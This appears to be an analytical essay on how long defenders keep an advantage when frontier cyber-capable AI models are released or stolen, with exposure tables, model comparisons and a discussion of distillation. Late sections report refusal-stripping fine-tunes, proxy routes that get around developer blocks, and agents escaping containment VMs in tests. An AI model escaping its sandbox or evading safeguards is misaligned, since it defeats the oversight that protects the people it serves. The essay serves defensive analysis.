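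The number of zero-days in the partners' products did not drop after Glasswing launched, as it should have if the project had already stopped attacks, but it may be too early to tell. Attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer before the launch, and the 13 firms together have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see. The data can't rule out a moderate change in either direction, but they do rule out a doubling of attacks, which is evidence against the fear that many more disclosures would immediately lead to many more attacks.

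The study also covers a period when few attackers could have had an equivalent model. Its one-month results end with flaws published in August 2026, about when the first comparable open-weight model came out. The results therefore show what defenders did with their head start, but give little evidence of how well that work protected anyone afterwards.

### How long a head start lasts without a theft

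If nobody steals the model, the head start lasts until attackers get a comparable one some other way, most likely from an open-weight release. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with the same score as a new open-weight one and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026 AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the next version, GLM-5.3, on an index that combines several cyber tests.

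AISI warned that how far open-weight models lagged behind older models doesn't predict how quickly they would repeat a big jump like Mythos Preview's. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well AI can build exploits. On one of these tests, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within five months. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. So even a company about to publish its weights gave some defenders a short head start.

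In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview, building exploits in 50 of 410 attempts compared with Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and cited CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It sells access to closed models, competes with Z.ai, and has argued that powerful cyber models need strong safeguards. A freely downloadable rival makes those safeguards look urgent. Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is very capable but not quite level. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for an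 open-weight model, though behind the leading closed ones. Counting back Epoch AI's 6-to-7-month lag from late August would make GLM-5.3 about as good as the best closed models of early 2026, which came out before Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's own attacks on Firefox leave little doubt that GLM-5.3 can do serious damage.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, objects that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the model isn't helping attackers, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used and investigations often take longer than a month.

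Rival companies can catch up even faster. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of Glasswing's launch, GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private and put safeguards around it, so this didn't end the defenders' head start the way an open-weight release would, but it gave thieves a second company to target for a model of about the same ability.

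### When the clock starts after a theft

A head start lasts from when defenders begin using the model until the attacker has a working equivalent. The April partners had about 143 days between Glasswing's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and somewhat more if they had the model in March. The organisations that joined on 2 June had about 87 days.

Theft can give an attacker a model months earlier than they would otherwise get it. The weights exist as soon as training ends, and earlier versions exist before that. Developers then test the model and often use it themselves before anyone outside the company can. A thief who steals it during this period has it before any defender outside the company. Some models, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, never become available to outside defenders, so a thief who stole one would have a tool those defenders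 lacked.

The thief still needs time, perhaps a few weeks, to get the stolen copy running. Defenders regain a little of their lost head start during that delay, but only if they already have access to the model.

An invented example shows what the lost time costs. Call a system exposed if it has a flaw that the model can find and nobody has installed a fix. If defenders work at a steady proportional rate, the share of systems still exposed after a head start of L days might be

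exp(−L / 60)

With this formula, exposure halves about every 42 days. The 60 is an assumption, chosen for illustration.

The attacker can keep doing damage after the first day, so it also matters how long systems stay exposed. If defenders start L days before the thief, the average exposure across all systems is 60 × exp(−L/60) days after the thief starts. If the thief starts first, every system is exposed for the thief's whole lead and then for another 60 days on average.

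| Head start | Case | Exposed when the attacker starts | Average days of exposure after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Open-weight equivalent after six months | 5% | 3 |
| 143 days | April partners before GLM-5.3 | 9% | 6 |
| 87 days | June partners before GLM-5.3 | 23% | 14 |
| 30 days | Theft a month after defenders get access | 61% | 36 |
| None | Theft on the day defenders get access | 100% | 60 |
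| Minus 60 days | Theft two months before that | 100% | 120 |

The first weeks of a head start reduce exposure the most. Losing the last 30 days of a 180-day head start raises exposure by about three percentage points, from 5% to 8%, while losing all of a 30-day head start raises it by 39 points. A theft late in the head start may therefore do little extra harm, but one near the beginning eliminates almost all of its intended benefit.

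The formula underestimates the risk to defenders in several ways. If a fifth of systems never get updates, 24% remain exposed after 180 days instead of 5%. Open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports by November, so the average patching time for their software is probably much longer than 60 days. If it were 180 days, a six-month head start would still leave 37% of systems exposed. A spy may also need only one exposed machine to get into the target network, and 5% of a million machines is 50,000.

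### If nobody notices the theft

A developer that doesn't know about a theft may continue with a cautious rollout, adding partners in batches over several months while the thief is using the model. In a rollout like Glasswing's, an organisation that joined in June would think it had a head start over attackers when it was two months or more behind one of them.

Developers can plan for this without knowing whether it has happened. Suppose defenders get access 60 days after training ends, and other attackers get an equivalent 180 days after that. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a state stole the model on the day training ended. Using the figures above, the expected exposure is

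0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 120 = 14.7 days

The theft is unlikely, but it accounts for four-fifths of the total expected exposure. If defenders instead got access on the day training ended, they would have no head start over a thief and 240 days over everyone else. Expected exposure would fall to about 7 days, with more than three-quarters of that improvement coming from the theft case.

The comparison gives a day of exposure to one secretive state the same weight as a day of exposure to every criminal who can download the model. A bank might reasonably reject that weighting, but for a defence ministry the state may well be the greater threat.

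Earlier access could also make theft more likely. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview through three outside cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic, and each additional service that runs a model may be another place to steal it from. But in the example, early access would have to raise the chance of theft from 10% to about 23% before it did more harm than good. That threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers, but it suggests developers should be cautious about keeping a finished model from defenders for long.

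### Scanning before release

A developer can also give defenders a head start by scanning important software with a new model before anyone outside the company has access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with GPT-5.6-Cyber. After training had finished, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that worked together. The first let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of a program, and the second let the attacker escape V8's internal sandbox. OpenAI reported both to Google, which had fixed the first by the time OpenAI announced the model in August.

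The same work turned up more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give a user extra privileges, at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system, and three critical ones in a widely used database. OpenAI was still working with maintainers to fix them when it announced the model.

A developer that scans software for flaws in-house avoids the risks of giving outsiders access to the model, and it can start the day training ends. But it can't read the source code of most closed programs, and somebody else has to repair the flaws it finds. Until they do, a thief inside the developer's network could steal the list of unrepaired flaws along with the weights.

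It would therefore make sense for a developer to scan the most widely used open-source code for flaws, report each one quickly and give the makers of closed software early access to the model so they can search their own code. Delaying general release by a month would give both groups extra time when it is most useful. The developer would lose sales by waiting, and a rival might release a comparable model in the meantime.

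### Who is outside the buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". At first only a few companies can build a model with that capability, but the cost of reproducing it falls until many people can. Toner argues that preventing this forever is unrealistic, so society should use the interval to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

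A theft ends defenders' buffer against the thief, but not against other attackers. Hospitals might still have five months to prepare for criminals with an open-weight model, even if a ministry has no time to prepare for the state that stole the frontier model. Toner's idea still applies, but the defenders who most need protection from foreign spies can't rely on it.

A stronger objection is that most of the world never gets to use the buffer directly. About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing therefore reached roughly one in a thousand of them at best. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made the same complaint when it announced GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools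 too. Z.ai gains customers and attention from this argument, but it could still be right.

Organisations outside the programme still benefit when software makers inside it release fixes, and they may also benefit indirectly. Mosk estimates that after the Glasswing firms got the model, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code cut their reports of flaws there by 57% and made about 2.5 times as many reports about other companies' software. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but some of the programme's benefit seems to have reached software whose makers had no access.

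Neither benefit does much for in-house software or badly configured networks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites Papadatos, who opposes open-weight releases of dangerous models and says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Slow response also limits the value of any short head start. A hospital that can't act on early access for six months is in much the same position as one that never got it.

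Excluding Chinese firms also puts people outside China at risk, because the firms' routers and cameras are in homes and offices all over the world, and attackers already use flaws in them to build networks of infected devices. If China stole the model, it could let its companies use it to defend their products, or it could keep the flaws for its own use.

Giving more defenders a head start can do more good than giving a few a longer one. Suppose a programme covers half of the systems that matter and runs for 180 days before attackers catch up. By the formula above, 5% of the covered half and all of the rest are still exposed, or about 52% overall. A programme that covered everyone for only 60 days would leave 37% exposed. This assumes that newcomers could use the model as well as Google's security team does, and most could not without help. It also ignores the risk that some of the newcomers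 would be attackers. But if a thief may already have the model, a long head start for a few defenders is a poor choice, because everyone else goes without protection for the sake of extra months that may not exist.

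## Whether newer versions keep defenders ahead of a stolen copy

A theft can wipe out the defenders' head start over the thief, but each later model may give them a new one, because the stolen copy stays as it was while the developer trains better models. If defenders search their software again with each new version, they should gradually fix every flaw the stolen copy could find, along with many it couldn't. The copy would eventually find nothing useful in software whose users install the fixes.

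Newer versions can keep defenders ahead of a stolen copy only if models improve quickly and a newer model finds nearly every vulnerability an older one could. The thief must also be unable to improve the copy, which may be the weakest assumption in the argument.

### How fast models are improving

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress with a measure called the cyber time horizon. AISI gives each model a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

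In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

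If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the developer's newest model has a horizon 2.4 times as long as the stolen copy's after six months and nearly six times as long after a year. If it doubles every eight months, the newest model's horizon is 2.8 times as long after a year.

The doubling-time estimate rests on limited data. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the strongest models properly. But leaving out any one earlier model changes the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

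AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and a thief could use far more. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so giving an old copy more tokens probably wouldn't make up for its age.

Scores on other tests kept rising rapidly through the autumn. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% on ExploitBench by early September, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, according to jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026).

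A thief who steals a model can miss improvements made only a few weeks later. AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further along in its development, and it finished a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. No model, including the earlier checkpoint, had finished that attack before.

### Whether newer models find what older ones did

The best comparison of two versions comes from a Linux kernel run in which OpenAI's cyber model exploited 948 flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the same harness, wrote exploits for 166. The cyber model's run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, or about $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

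The totals don't show how many of the 166 flaws Sol found are among the new model's 948. If all of them are, fixing the 948 would leave a thief who holds Sol with none of its kernel exploits. But the new model could find nearly six times as many flaws as Sol and still miss a few that Sol found, and the thief may need only one.

Firefox and curl have each been through several searches:

| Software | Search | New finds |
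|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 security bugs |
| Firefox | Mythos Preview, April | 271 security bugs, 180 of them high-severity |
| Firefox | GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November | 81 high-severity vulnerabilities |
| curl | Three AI tools, over 8–10 months to May | A dozen or more vulnerabilities, among 200–300 bug fixes |
| curl | Mythos Preview, May | 1 low-severity vulnerability and about 20 other bugs |
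| curl | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 5 low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 other bugs |

The increase from 22 flaws found in Firefox with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview exaggerates the difference between the models. Schneier quotes both figures from Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Anthropic ran the scan that found the first 22, and Mozilla then built its own harness and found many more with Opus 4.6 before trying Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla's engineers, credits better techniques as well as better models.

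The same account shows that other methods still found bugs after Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 came from other models in the same harness, and another third from techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview might have found these bugs eventually, so they don't prove that there were bugs it couldn't find.

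The record for curl is more encouraging. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says that his team accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report. He concluded that the model was not much better than the tools he had already used, though he noted that those tools had come first and had easier bugs to find. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he says that Anthropic's scanner returned 45 reports in November and the team accepted five, all low-severity. It seems that repeated searches can leave a careful project with few serious flaws for a strong model to find.

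But people are still finding flaws in curl. The team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and November 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to May. Many researchers are searching the code with different models and prompts, and Stenberg wants repeated scans until they "truly stop finding new problems".

### The cost of a blind spot

In the imaginary program with 1,000 flaws, the thief finds about 16 that the defender misses when both sides have the old model and the defender makes 300 runs to the thief's 100. If the defender switches to a new model that is five times as likely to find each medium flaw and ten times as likely to find each hard one, that number drops below one.

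If the new model always misses one flaw in twenty, spread evenly across the program, the number of flaws that only the thief finds rises to about 40. That is worse for the defender than not upgrading. Nobody knows how large such blind spots are in practice, but the defender needs only another 300 runs with the old model to bring the number of flaws that only the thief finds back to about one.

Defenders should therefore keep running an old version after they get a better one, especially if they suspect the old one has been stolen. They can do this only if the developer keeps the old model available. A thief who also uses other companies' models can exploit other blind spots, so defenders have reason to run those models too.

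### Machines that stay out of date

A better model protects a machine only if somebody installs the fixes. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. This firmware starts a machine before its operating system loads. An internal research model helped find the flaw and Anthropic helped patch it, but the company expected that the fix could take months to reach servers already in use.

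Some systems never get the fix. jyn points out that a patched Linux kernel doesn't protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

On a machine like that, the stolen copy's age barely matters. An attack that works on the day of the theft will still work three years later, no matter how many better models have come out, unless the operator has added another barrier.

Attackers also don't need the best model for most targets. Suppose breaking into a company would take a human expert eight hours, and the stolen copy can do it reliably. A newer model that can do tasks that take an expert 48 hours doesn't make the company any safer unless somebody uses it to improve the company's defences. The fixed limit on the stolen copy's abilities protects a browser whose makers keep removing flaws much better than it protects a badly run office network.

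### New code

Software changes all the time, and each change can introduce flaws, so attackers with even an old copy of the model keep getting new code to search. Stenberg reports that curl's developers merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks, including some 200 bug fixes.

Defenders see new code first. Mozilla planned to scan each change as it enters Firefox's code, and curl's developers already have AI tools review changes before accepting them. Flaws they catch at this stage never reach users. The thief can find only the flaws that the newer model missed, so a better model may give defenders their clearest advantage here. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, admits that the project still merges bugs despite these checks.

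Design changes can protect software from both old and new models. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates that JavaScript objects share. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes, and later found in its logs many failed attempts by AI models to use this route. But no single change prevents every vulnerability. By Stenberg's count, writing curl in a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed in 2026.

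### Who gets the newest model

Newer versions keep defenders ahead of a stolen copy only if defenders can use them, and many can't. The public had to wait two months after Mythos Preview for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

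A newer model can be less useful for some defensive work. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports a test in which models had to exploit flaws in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, which many companies run. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even with the reduced safeguards of Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built. One took over Chrome after a single click, and another ran code on a Linux machine without the user doing anything. Anyone who stole that model would stay ahead of outside defenders until Anthropic or a competitor gave those defenders an equally capable one.

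Open-source maintainers can still benefit from models they cannot use, because Anthropic runs its free scans with its strongest models and repeats them periodically.

A developer may also pause training for safety reasons. At AISI's rate, a two-month pause would leave the next model's horizon about a quarter shorter than it would have been at that date without the pause. The thief could use the time to catch up. But there would also be no stronger model to steal for a while, so the pause's net effect on defenders could be small.

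### Better tools and further training

The thief can also improve the copy. The cheapest way is to build a better harness, which can help a lot, as Mozilla found. When Mozilla first used models such as GPT-4 to check code for flaws, they raised too many false alarms to be useful. It later gave newer models a harness that let them write and run tests, so they could confirm real bugs and discard false alarms.

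Once the model can run tests, further refinements to the harness seem to add less. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of finding bugs in which software breaks its own unwritten rules, and the simplest methods worked best. Galea Curmi and Wilde likewise found that a more elaborate harness barely helped GPT-5.5. A thief who already has a decent harness should probably expect modest gains from improving it, though a clever new prompt may still turn up bugs the same model missed before.

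Further training can remove a model's refusals and add to its skills. People already use it to remove refusals from open-weight models. Within about a week of GLM-5.3-Flash's release, jyn pointed to a modified version whose makers said it refused none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber by training GPT-6 Astra further, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much skill extra training can add. InternetUA reports that Cyber succeeded in 40.3% of attempts to attack web applications without their source code, compared with 32% for Astra. Some of that difference may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. A state with experienced AI engineers could train a stolen copy in a similar way, although there is no public case of one doing so.

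### Distillation

A thief could also train the stolen copy on answers from newer models, a technique called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

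According to the agencies, the companies reach the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which get around the developers' geographic limits. Teams share premium subscriptions to save money, and their software switches to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies want developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the models' answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

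Companies can distill a new model soon after its release. Fable 5 came out in June, and by September the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. The evidence is less convincing for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company copied doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from that data.

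The advisory is about companies training their own models. Nobody has publicly documented a thief distilling a newer model into stolen weights, but the method would be much the same. A stolen frontier model would also have less to learn. Hacking skill may be the hardest part to copy, since developers' safeguards block most requests for exploits. The skills listed in the advisory include software engineering and work as an agent, which would also help a model attack software.

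### Research and repeat theft

A thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. If a thief got the same benefit, a year's work would take about ten weeks. He thinks this could help a lagging country overtake its rivals.

That is conjecture, and the factor of five is only an illustration. The thief would still need chips for experiments, while the original developer would have newer models to speed up its work. Banerjee also suggests that prompting a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal research secrets. A commenter on his essay doubted this because the outputs of current models don't reveal how their developers trained them.

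The simplest way to update a stolen copy is to steal the next version. Banerjee says a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but he wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many. The developer can respond only to a theft it notices, and the thief may have learned a lot about the developer's network the first time.

A thief might use a stolen model to help steal its successor, though it is unknown whether any has. InternetUA reports that in controlled tests of OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents running on GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to break out of the small virtual machines meant to contain them. A thief could use a stolen model to look for similar flaws, but OpenAI can run these tests first, with a newer model and full knowledge of its own systems.

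If open-weight models overtake the stolen copy, the thief can use them instead of improving it. These models have recently trailed closed models by around six months, and by less on some tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6%, according to jyn, so a thief would have done as well on that test with a free download as with stolen Sol weights. The stolen weights would still have given the thief an advantage on ExploitBench, where Sol scored 78.5% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

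### When the lead lasts, shrinks or reverses

A rough calculation shows how much these possibilities matter. Assume that the best model's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the thief steals a model on the day its training ends, and most defenders get each new model four months after its training ends. Open-weight models match each new model six months after most defenders get it. The table gives the defender's horizon divided by the thief's, so a number below 1 means the thief has the better model.

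| Case | Day of theft | 6 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender gets models immediately, copy never improves | 1 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 34 |
| Defender waits four months, copy never improves | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 19 |
| Defender waits four months, thief switches to open-weight models once they are better | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Defender waits four months, thief steals the newest model every six months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

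In the last case the ratio rises to 1.3 just before each new theft and then falls back, so the defender is ahead for only about two months in every six. The very large numbers in the first two rows are unlikely in practice, because a thief would have little reason to keep using a two-year-old copy when better models were free to download. A lasting twofold or threefold lead is more plausible, provided the thief can't steal again.

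Defenders' lead shrinks if distillation brings open-weight models closer to the frontier, or if further training improves the stolen copy. It reverses if the thief can keep stealing internal models before defenders get them. Preventing a second theft may therefore help defenders more than making the next model slightly better.
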